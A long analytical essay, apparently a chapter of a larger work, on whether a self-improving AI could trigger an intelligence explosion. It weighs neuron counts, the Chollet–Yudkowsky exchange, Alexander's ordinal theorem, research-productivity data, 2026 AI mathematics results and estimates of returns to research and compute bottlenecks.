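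Neuron counts suggest that the arrangement of neurons matters at least as much to intelligence as their number. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and estimated about 28 billion for a chimpanzee. They also found 257 billion in an African elephant, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer most involved in reasoning, has only about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in a person. But the number in the cortex doesn't fully explain human intelligence either, because another team counted about 37 billion neurons there in a pilot whale.

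Yudkowsky, too, attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better organisation. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he says the two species share 95% of their genetic material. That figure is weak evidence that a small redesign was enough, because the other 5% is about 150 million letters of DNA, and nobody knows how many of them affect thinking. Anatomy is better evidence, because the human brain looks much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with a larger prefrontal cortex and has no major new organ.

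Evolution did not become a better designer as its products became more intelligent. The fossil record is therefore evidence about only half of the thesis, namely how hard it is for a process of roughly constant skill to improve a mind. If such a process made steady progress, a designer that also improves should do better, unless the work gets much harder above the human level. Yudkowsky knows of no reason to expect a sudden rise in difficulty there, but the fossil record cannot rule one out.

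### Gains that come only once

Larger brains only partly explain why people have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. There are also many more people than chimpanzees, and speech and writing let people build on each other's discoveries. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. A modern doctor can cure far more diseases than a medieval one, almost entirely because of techne.

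Yudkowsky discusses at length the sceptical argument that language was a threshold a species can cross only once. If most of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from language, then a machine that surpassed people in brain size or design as much as people surpass chimpanzees might gain very little by comparison.

Yudkowsky answers that people may have barely crossed the threshold. They pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while an AI system could copy everything it knows into a thousand others. A sceptic can reply that the first step, from keeping no knowledge to keeping a little, might matter more than all later improvements. He then asks why the printing press, which only made sharing easier, seems to have changed civilisation more than writing did.

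Culture also can't replace the ability to think. Some people never understand linear algebra, even with good textbooks, and Yudkowsky's imagined defender of intelligence doubts that chimpanzees would understand it in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly between brains. So progress seems to require both individual ability and accumulated knowledge. Nobody knows how to divide the credit between them, which makes the Moon landing a poor measure of what a larger or better brain is worth. Yudkowsky admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute the idea of one-time gains. He thinks people have crossed some thresholds but probably not all the big ones.

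### Achievement within the top 1%

Very able people share a culture with everyone else, so comparing them with each other avoids part of this problem. The best-known research is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Researchers give the SAT, an American university entrance test, to children under 13 who do extremely well at school, then follow them for decades. Ordinary school tests are too easy to separate these children, but their SAT scores vary widely.

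In 2008 the psychologists Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1% in mathematics on a childhood test more than 25 years earlier. Among people with the same highest degree, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. In 2013 Harrison Kell, Lubinski and Benbow described 320 people who had been in the top 0.01% in mathematical or verbal reasoning. By the age of 38, 44% of them had a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine, compared with about 2% of American adults. In a separate group of 259 people from a programme at Duke University, 37% had a doctorate by the age of 40.

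These results contradict the popular idea that ability stops mattering once it is high enough, but they can't show whether achievement rises in proportion to ability. SAT scores, like IQs, only rank people. The patent figures record only whether someone has a patent, so one minor invention counts the same as fifty important ones. Degrees and academic jobs are partly competitive, so a small lead can decide who gets them. The studies also compare people who already differed in family background, interests and ambition as well as ability. Finally, almost none of these people were designing minds.

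### Chollet's octopus and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that a mind cannot become ever more intelligent just by improving its own brain. He thinks intelligence depends on having the right body, and doubts that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus. It also depends on upbringing, because children who grow up without human company may never learn to speak. Above all, he thinks that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. It takes a whole civilisation to produce AI, so he expects the next AI to come from a civilisation of people and machines rather than from a single machine.

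In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky goes through the essay point by point. He accepts that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but denies that the amount must be large. His example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

The rule starts at 50% and moves towards the coin's true bias. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 66.5%. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, a rule with that number built in predicts better at first. The general rule nearly catches up within a few hundred tosses, and it also works for every other coin. Similarly, an AI might need three days to learn to use an octopus's body, and Yudkowsky asks why that would matter.

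He has a similar answer on culture. Human Go players learn from other players and from records of past games, and no person could reinvent all that alone and beat the champions. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did it in three days by playing against itself. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that a single system can never overtake what a civilisation has accumulated. But Go has simple rules, and a computer can simulate it perfectly and play millions of games in days. AI developers have no such simulator for the real world, and training a large model to see whether a new idea works takes time and a lot of computing power.

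Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power and would solve the major outstanding problems, and that they don't. The studies of gifted youth show that achievement keeps rising even at the top of the ability range, but not how steeply. Yudkowsky mainly replies that the differences between people are too small to settle the question. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, and it didn't run 10,000 times faster. He asks why the same reasoning would not prove that no human could reach the Moon, given that the cleverest chimpanzees failed to build rockets.

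Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which world champion Garry Kasparov played alone against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Kasparov won. The game suggests that human brains combine inefficiently, so a machine might match a civilisation's results with less total brainpower. The game is weaker evidence about research, because thousands of people can work on different research problems at once.

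The two also disagree about bottlenecks. Chollet wrote that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky, who defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, finds this startling. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have the same computers as today, and guesses that their progress might be only fifty times as fast because they would have to wait for their experiments. That speedup is far less than proportional, but it would still fit half a century of research into a year.

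Chollet's broadest claim is that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice, because some parts of the system hold back the others. Yudkowsky answers that world economic output has grown exponentially for a long time. This refutes the claim as Chollet stated it, but the world economy also fits his general view, since billions of people, their tools and their institutions improve together.

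Much of the dispute is about how much of civilisation one AI system can contain. Chalmers replies to similar objections that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, developers can give an AI system a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with. Current language models learn from a large part of what people have written, and companies run many copies of them with access to software tools, so they are not the isolated brains that Chollet argued against. His objection still applies to whatever these systems must get from outside, such as new chips and experimental results.

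### Alexander's theorem about designers

Samuel Alexander (2019) proved in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* that, under certain conditions, a machine's designer is always more intelligent than the machine. This seems to rule out even the first step of the loop, in which a designer builds a machine more intelligent than itself.

His measure uses ordinals, which are numbers for positions in a sequence. They continue past all the ordinary counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω (omega), the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and much later ω × 2 and ω². Alexander names each ordinal with a computer program that prints other programs:

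- A program that prints nothing stands for 0.
- A program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2.
- A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω.

In general, a program stands for the smallest ordinal above all those whose programs it prints. Naming ever larger ordinals requires repeatedly noticing a pattern and finding a way to jump past it. Alexander conjectures that each jump takes more intelligence than the last. He therefore imagines a machine with unlimited time to think, and defines its intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal named by a program that the machine knows is a valid name.

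Suppose machine B recognises the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but nothing higher, so its level is ω. Machine A knows B's code, so it can write a program that runs B and prints every program B recognises. A also knows that B never believes anything false, so it knows that everything on this list is a valid name. The new program is therefore a valid name for ω. A recognises a program for ω and B doesn't, so A's level is higher. The same reasoning works for every B.

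If every designer knows the code of the machine it builds and knows that the machine is truthful, each machine is less intelligent than its maker. The decline also has to end, because every descending series of ordinals stops after a finite number of steps, so even someone who rejects Alexander's measure has to accept that no endless chain of such machines exists. Alexander presents this as evidence against an intelligence explosion but does not think it rules one out.

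The weak point is the knowledge he requires of the designer. A company that trains an AI model has its code, in the sense that it stores all the model's numbers and can run it, but it does not know that the model is always right, even about mathematics. Developers adjust the numbers until the answers improve, without understanding what most of the numbers do. They can test the result and come to trust it, but the theorem requires certainty. Natural selection produced human minds without any designer who knew anything about them. When another critic argued that designing a superhuman mind would require complete self-knowledge, Chalmers replied in 2012 that machine learning and artificial evolution do not require it.

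A machine can also learn things after its designer has finished. Alexander suggests telling the designer everything the machine has observed. This restores the theorem, but only for a designer who knows more than the one who built the machine.

His measure also ignores speed. Someone who fully understands a pocket calculator ranks above it, though the calculator multiplies much faster. A designer with a higher ordinal than the machine it builds might likewise need a million years to find an improvement that the machine finds in a day. An intelligence explosion depends on what machines can design in the time they have, and the theorem sets no limit on that.

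Alexander describes an exception. If two designers each write half of a machine's code and keep their half secret, neither knows all of it, and the machine could be more intelligent than either of them. But if they pool their knowledge, they count as one designer and the theorem applies.

The theorem matters most for an AI system that builds only successors it can prove truthful. Such a system could still build successors that think faster, but by Alexander's measure they would always be less intelligent than the system itself.

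## Whether discoveries become harder to make as knowledge grows

Even if better designers build better machines, the gains can shrink because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. It takes minutes to catch each of the first fish, which are easily fooled and live in shallow water, but days or weeks to catch each of the shrewder, deeper fish that remain. According to Thorstad, many social scientists think that nearly all research gets harder in this way beyond a certain point.

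If discoveries in AI research become harder to make as knowledge grows, a machine that is 10% better at design than its predecessor may still find a smaller improvement, because its predecessor already made the easy ones.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same doubling

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Research productivity is the progress obtained per unit of research effort, and these economists calculate it as

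research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in something measurable, such as the number of transistors on a chip. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. A company that spends $100 million when such workers earn $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if much of the money goes on equipment. If 1,000 effective researchers once improved a product by 5% a year, and it now takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level.

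Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace from 1971 to 2014 required the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites against Bostrom. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in the whole US economy by the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. These figures imply that this growth is now a little over half as fast as it was in the 1930s.

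Progress doesn't necessarily slow as discoveries become harder to make. Chip makers increased their research effort as fast as the work got harder, and growth stayed exponential for four decades. Research effort across the whole economy rose even more, yet economic growth slowed. The blog Nintil summarizes the finding as the US spending more to get the same yearly progress, and mentions a 2020 follow-up study, which found that research productivity was falling in Germany and China too.

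Research productivity has also fallen in agriculture, though less sharply. Thorstad reports that rich countries' spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in yields per acre fell by 15%. By the formula above, research productivity roughly halved over those twenty years.

Productivity fell much more steeply in drug research. In 2012 the drug researcher Jack Scannell and his colleagues found that American regulators had approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Scannell's team blamed stricter regulation and competition from older drugs, which stay on sale cheaply after their patents expire, and did not consider a shortage of easy discoveries the main cause. A new drug has to work better than a cheap, effective old one to be worth developing,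 so success becomes rarer even if useful molecules are as easy to find as before. The decline also stopped around 2010 and then partly reversed, which would be unexpected if researchers were using up a fixed supply of discoveries.

### Disputes about the measurements

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the economists' paper, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. As with Bostrom's recalcitrance, the result depends on whether we count doublings or units. Chip researchers have become far more productive if we measure their output by transistors added. The objection is fair as a criticism of the phrase "harder to find", but percentage growth is the right benchmark for the claim that intelligence grows exponentially.

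The measure of effort is also open to question because it counts every dollar equally. If a growing profession takes in less able people, measured research productivity falls even if ideas are no harder to find.

The most direct recent challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues. They matched patents to American firms over 46 years so they could study how researchers produce ideas separately from how ideas produce growth. Patents per researcher had risen. They found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents, and the link between patents and a firm's growth had stayed fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patenting had weakened.

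If they are right, the slowdown behind the economy-wide figure had causes other than research. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms can file more of them for smaller advances. The result also barely affects the figure for Moore's law, which is based on transistor counts. That figure is more relevant here because it concerns a single technology that has a clear measure of progress and on which AI depends.

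### Fishing out and the burden of knowledge

Research can get harder for two different reasons. "Fishing out" means that the easy discoveries have already been made, which would be a problem for any researcher, human or machine. The "burden of knowledge" is the time it takes to learn what others have already discovered, which grows each year.

In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) set out the second idea, that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. People can respond by studying for longer or specializing more narrowly, and specialists have to work in teams. Jones found this pattern in American patent records, where inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, inventors became less likely to switch fields, and teams grew by about 17% per decade.

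Machines may avoid much of this burden. Every human researcher starts with no knowledge, spends twenty years or more in education, and eventually retires. A company can train one AI model on the literature of every field and then copy it. Each copy starts with what the original learned, so it needs no separate training and doesn't have to specialize in one area, such as geometry or number theory.

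AI seems to have done some of the mathematics of 2026 without that burden. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the disproof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

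Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to a large release of OpenAI results that October. One response is from Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how changing systems behave in the long run. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in the AI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The technique was already in print, but nobody who knew it had also known both problems.

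These examples do not show how much of the difficulty of research comes from the burden of knowledge. Humans also carry techniques between fields, though less often. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier test on number sequences in which giving AI systems a library of mathematical papers made no difference to how many conjectures they settled. The systems may already have learned what they needed in training, or those conjectures may have needed little outside knowledge.

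Escaping the burden might also bring only one large gain. Decades of specialisation have left many pairs of ideas that no one person knew well enough to combine. A machine that knows all of these ideas can combine them quickly, but further progress then requires new ones. At least some of the new results supply them. Quanta Magazine reports that within days of the unit distance result, related techniques had solved other important problems. A discovery can make others easier, so the pond comparison is misleading in that respect.

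### Felten's comparison with chess

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in 2018 that returns could shrink even for a machine with no human weaknesses. His post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for information technology policy, starts from computer chess. For more than thirty years, computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, while the programs' Elo ratings rose in a straight line. Suppose that designing machines is similar, so that multiplying a machine's intelligence only adds a fixed amount to its skill as a designer. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

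rate of improvement = k × log(intelligence)

The table compares this with two other kinds of growth. In all three, a machine starts with an intelligence of 10 and at first gains 1 point a year.

| Rise in intelligence | Constant gain | Felten's equation | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 90 years | 55 years | 23 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 years | 340 years | 23 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 years | 2,460 years | 23 years |

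Felten calls the result "barely more than linear". The feedback never disappears, but it is weaker than in the growth equation with any exponent p above zero.

Felten considers whether machine design is like chess to be a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that checked every possibility would need about 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead. By contrast, sorting a list twice as long takes only slightly more than twice the work. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design has returns like those in chess, but writes, "We can't know for sure."

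Complexity theory is unlikely to settle this question soon, because it applies to precisely defined problems, and "build a more intelligent machine" is not precisely defined. Designers also only have to find a better machine, not the best possible one.

Ord objects to calling progress in Elo ratings linear, but Felten's step from chess to design also has a more specific weakness. His equation assumes that a designer of a given skill adds a fixed number of points of intelligence each year, and his own chess example suggests otherwise. The people who designed chess programs presumably changed little in ability over thirty years, yet by his account the efficiency of their algorithms grew exponentially, which means they added a percentage each year.

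If intelligence is measured in the same way as that efficiency, and a designer's skill sets the percentage, the growth rate becomes k × intelligence × log(intelligence), which is Ord's formula for a double exponential. The same assumption about skill therefore gives almost linear growth if skill adds points, and explosive growth if it adds percentages. The chess programmers provide only weak evidence that skill adds percentages, because they also had ever faster computers for testing their ideas. Felten's conclusion that Good was wrong to call an explosion unquestionable is better supported.

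### Open problems solved in 2026

Mathematics can be used to test whether problems are hard in themselves or whether their difficulty depends on who is trying to solve them. For decades, people had failed to solve many famous problems, and in 2026 a new kind of solver tried them.

The broadest count is in the blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when at most four were resolved in any year. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November, working with the company's Claude models.

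*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an older AI Impacts survey, collected conjectures from Wikipedia and found that about half were resolved within a hundred years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about two out of a hundred open conjectures every three years.

In its survey, AI Impacts also found that a conjecture's yearly chance of being solved stayed roughly constant as it aged. This is mildly surprising if the fishing theory is right, because if mathematicians solve the easy conjectures first, those still open after a century should be harder, and the chance should fall. Better methods and more mathematicians may have made up for the greater difficulty, and AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the figures.

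Ranking problems by how often papers mention them does not depend on what AI finds easy, provided that the count leaves out papers written after the problems were solved. But mentions measure attention, which is only loosely related to difficulty. Papers may mention a conjecture often because many other results depend on it, and they may rarely mention a hard problem in a small field.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% in special cases. For 42% of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level. They put the cost at very roughly $100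 to $1,000 per result.

OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. That is extraordinary for research problems, but the model still made no progress on more than 90%.

### Which problems a new solver takes first

There is little evidence for the explanation that the solved problems were of a kind that suits machines. A computer can, for instance, search for a counterexample, a single case that proves a general claim false, without any deep theory. But only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. Among his top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

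There is better evidence that AI took easier problems first. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems that Erdős posed. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved by August 2026 were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. At least three of the solved problems, including the unit distance problem, were famous and had been the subject of many papers. Adamczewski and Bloom also repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that "Successes are announced and failures are not", which makes it hard to know how often AI fails.

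To get a proper success rate, the research group Epoch AI had Bloom choose 68 of the hardest and most interesting open Erdős problems in advance. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

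Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. It solved five problems in all, two of them on every attempt. It failed in all 172 attempts on the other 63. The first run cost about $20,000 and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the average cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000. This illustrates fishing out when the solver stays the same. It solves the easy problems quickly, and more effort then solves few others.

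An older Epoch AI test, on problems with known answers, found something similar. Over 32 runs of GPT-5, each doubling of the number of runs added fewer new solutions than the one before, and the share of problems solved at least once seemed to be levelling off below 50%. Other models solved some problems that GPT-5 had not, which brought the share to 57%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 hard Erdős problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. Problems that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve before September had been solved by the end of October. This may be partly because OpenAI spent more or didn't always require a proof in Lean, which can take far more work than the mathematics. For the unit distance problem, the original proof was 18 pages and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

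The evidence therefore supports both explanations. Difficulty depends on the solver, since machines solved problems in months that people had failed to solve for decades. Each solver also has its own easy problems and runs through them first. The Riemann hypothesis shows both effects. In OpenAI's October release, a model proved part of it by ruling out exceptions in a region where nobody had been able to. OpenAI used a different procedure from its standard one, which averaged three hours of computing per result, and Leech and colleagues infer that this result took far more. So the problem was hard for the machine too, but the complete proof followed less than seven weeks later.

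The claim that a machine solved a problem because it was easy for machines needs a separate measure of difficulty, such as cost. Otherwise, it could explain every success. Six months of results from rapidly improving models also can't show how quickly one model would run out of problems. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a warning that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce. Mathematicians can pose new problems, but finding out which are fruitful takes time.

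The number of solved problems is also a poor measure of how much useful knowledge has grown. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For a signal of a million numbers, the improvement in the formula would save less than a billionth of the work. But Aaronson expects practical benefits once people understand and build on the new ideas.

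Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to machines, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for a physical experiment, whereas a clinical trial takes years. AI research falls in between because researchers can test many ideas on small models in hours, but some ideas need a large training run.

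## Whether self-improving research can outpace the rising difficulty

Chip makers kept growth exponential for four decades by adding researchers as fast as the work got harder. The supply of people limits how long that can last. If the researchers were AI programs, making them more efficient would let the same computers run more of them. Research could then speed up even as it got harder, if each improvement added enough AI researchers to make up for the extra difficulty of the next.

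### Jones's equation

Most recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. (He later helped to measure the fall in research productivity for chips and the US economy.)

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI, it usually means algorithmic efficiency.
- L is the amount of research labour.
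- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed team improves the technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, that percentage halves whenever A doubles.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

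If β is above zero, the percentage growth rate that a research team of fixed size can produce keeps falling. Jones explained long-run growth by arguing that better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers AI systems that can do research as well as people, so that AI labour is compute, C, multiplied by efficiency, A. If we put C × A in place of L and hold compute fixed, the equation becomes

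rate of improvement = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the earlier growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, meaning that extra labour speeds growth up more than extra difficulty slows it down.

Economists usually express the same condition through the returns to research, r, which is λ divided by β. If λ is 1 and r is 2, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency twice, to four times its old level. If r is 0.5 instead, efficiency rises to only about 1.4 times its old level. Both r and p exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values generally differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5.

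Suppose that λ is 1, that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Work needed for a doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1.07 | 1.91 times | 0.96 times | 8.2 years |
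| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 0.83 | 2.31 times | 1.15 times | 20.6 years |

At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years. At r = 1.07, they would take almost 23 years, and the first ten, a roughly thousandfold gain in efficiency, would look much like ordinary exponential growth.

### Acceleration while every step gets harder

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes three papers, and the one after that takes four and a half. Each doubling requires 50% more work than the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. The first three doublings therefore take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months,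 and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

If each doubling instead requires three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows if the number of papers required more than doubles each time, and speeds up if it less than doubles.

This answers one of Thorstad's main arguments, that falling research productivity is a reason to expect intelligence to grow slowly. Research productivity falls in both versions of the example, but the outcome depends on how steeply it falls compared with the growth in labour. For chips, the eighteenfold rise in effort was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 5. Davidson's estimates for computing hardware are between 5 and 7. Growth stayed exponential rather than speeding up because doubling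 the number of transistors on a chip did not double the number of people designing chips.

The figures for the whole US economy imply an r of about 0.3, which is much less favourable to an explosion. With that value, growth would have slowed even if better technology had supplied research labour in the way Ord describes. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with either accelerating or slowing growth, and the answer for AI depends on measurements from AI research.

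Progress could also be fast for a while with r below 1. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They guessed that this much extra labour might shorten the doubling time for AI software from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software would improve about thirtyfold in less than a year.

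### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of human effort. The simplest method divides one growth rate by the other, but it is reliable only if both have grown steadily for a long time.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show that dividing the growth rate of output by that of input can give a badly wrong estimate of r. They studied Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep unusually detailed records. They measured output by converting gains in Elo rating into savings in computing power, and input by the number of test runs the developers completed each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. Fitting Jones's equation to the full record gave 0.83. According to the fitted equation, progress was still slowing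 down, so the higher estimate relied on a growth rate that could not last.

Other estimates are mostly higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several of them, including two from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*:

- Computer chess, from Erdil and colleagues: 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12.
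- Computer vision, from Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025): 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.
- Computer vision, from Ho and Whitfill: 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09.
- Language models, also from Ho and Whitfill: 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

Only the last range lies entirely above 1. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure effort, but some may be real, since chess programs could be harder to improve than language models.

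For language models, Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting published papers on the subject. This leaves out useful work in other fields, such as the computer vision research to which "residual connections", now used in language models, owe a lot. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, while compute spending rose 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two-thirds of the effort, r is about 0.96. Counting papers gives 1.89, so the two measures put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

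The OpenAI measure has the opposite gap, because it leaves out everyone who works elsewhere. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. Including universities would therefore lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

Measures of output are also poor. The estimate for vision depends on a study which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, with a margin of error from four to 25 months. For most fields, researchers have only an average rate of progress like this one, so they can't check whether Jones's equation fits.

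Erdil and colleagues had 66 years of figures for the US economy, but research effort and technology rose so closely together that the figures provided only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They couldn't statistically rule out that the measured research effort had no effect at all. Few people would conclude that research is useless, but this is a serious weakness in the economy-wide evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

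Eth and Davidson first put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They start from estimates like those above and raise them because algorithms are not the only source of progress. Developers also improve models after the main training, for instance by giving them tools, and models gain abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. They think each of these might double r, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while compute was growing quickly, and their scenario holds compute fixed.

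### Experiments that thinking cannot replace

That last adjustment is meant to allow for bottlenecks. Thorstad's objection to the intelligence explosion is that a process moves no faster than its slowest essential part. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a similar point about economic growth in 2019. According to Tadepalli, they stressed that explosive growth requires full automation, because a few essential tasks that stay slow can hold back everything else.

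If a research project takes ten days of thinking and ten days of waiting for experiments, even instant thinking would only halve the time it takes.

Researchers might avoid some of the waiting by thinking harder about which experiments to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1, so enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

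Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what explosive growth would require if AI did the research with fixed compute:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r must be higher, by an amount that depends on how much compute matters. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the research input, r must be above 3.
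- If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough. Ideas would have to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending that compute's share is about two-thirds. At that share, even their central estimate for language models, 1.89, is well short of the 3 required.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used more of it per employee. The more readily they replaced labour with compute as prices changed, the higher σ should be. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes and an intelligence explosion is possible.

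But ten times as much compute allows no more experiments if each must be ten times as large. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. They estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour brings no extra progress unless the number of large experiments also rises.

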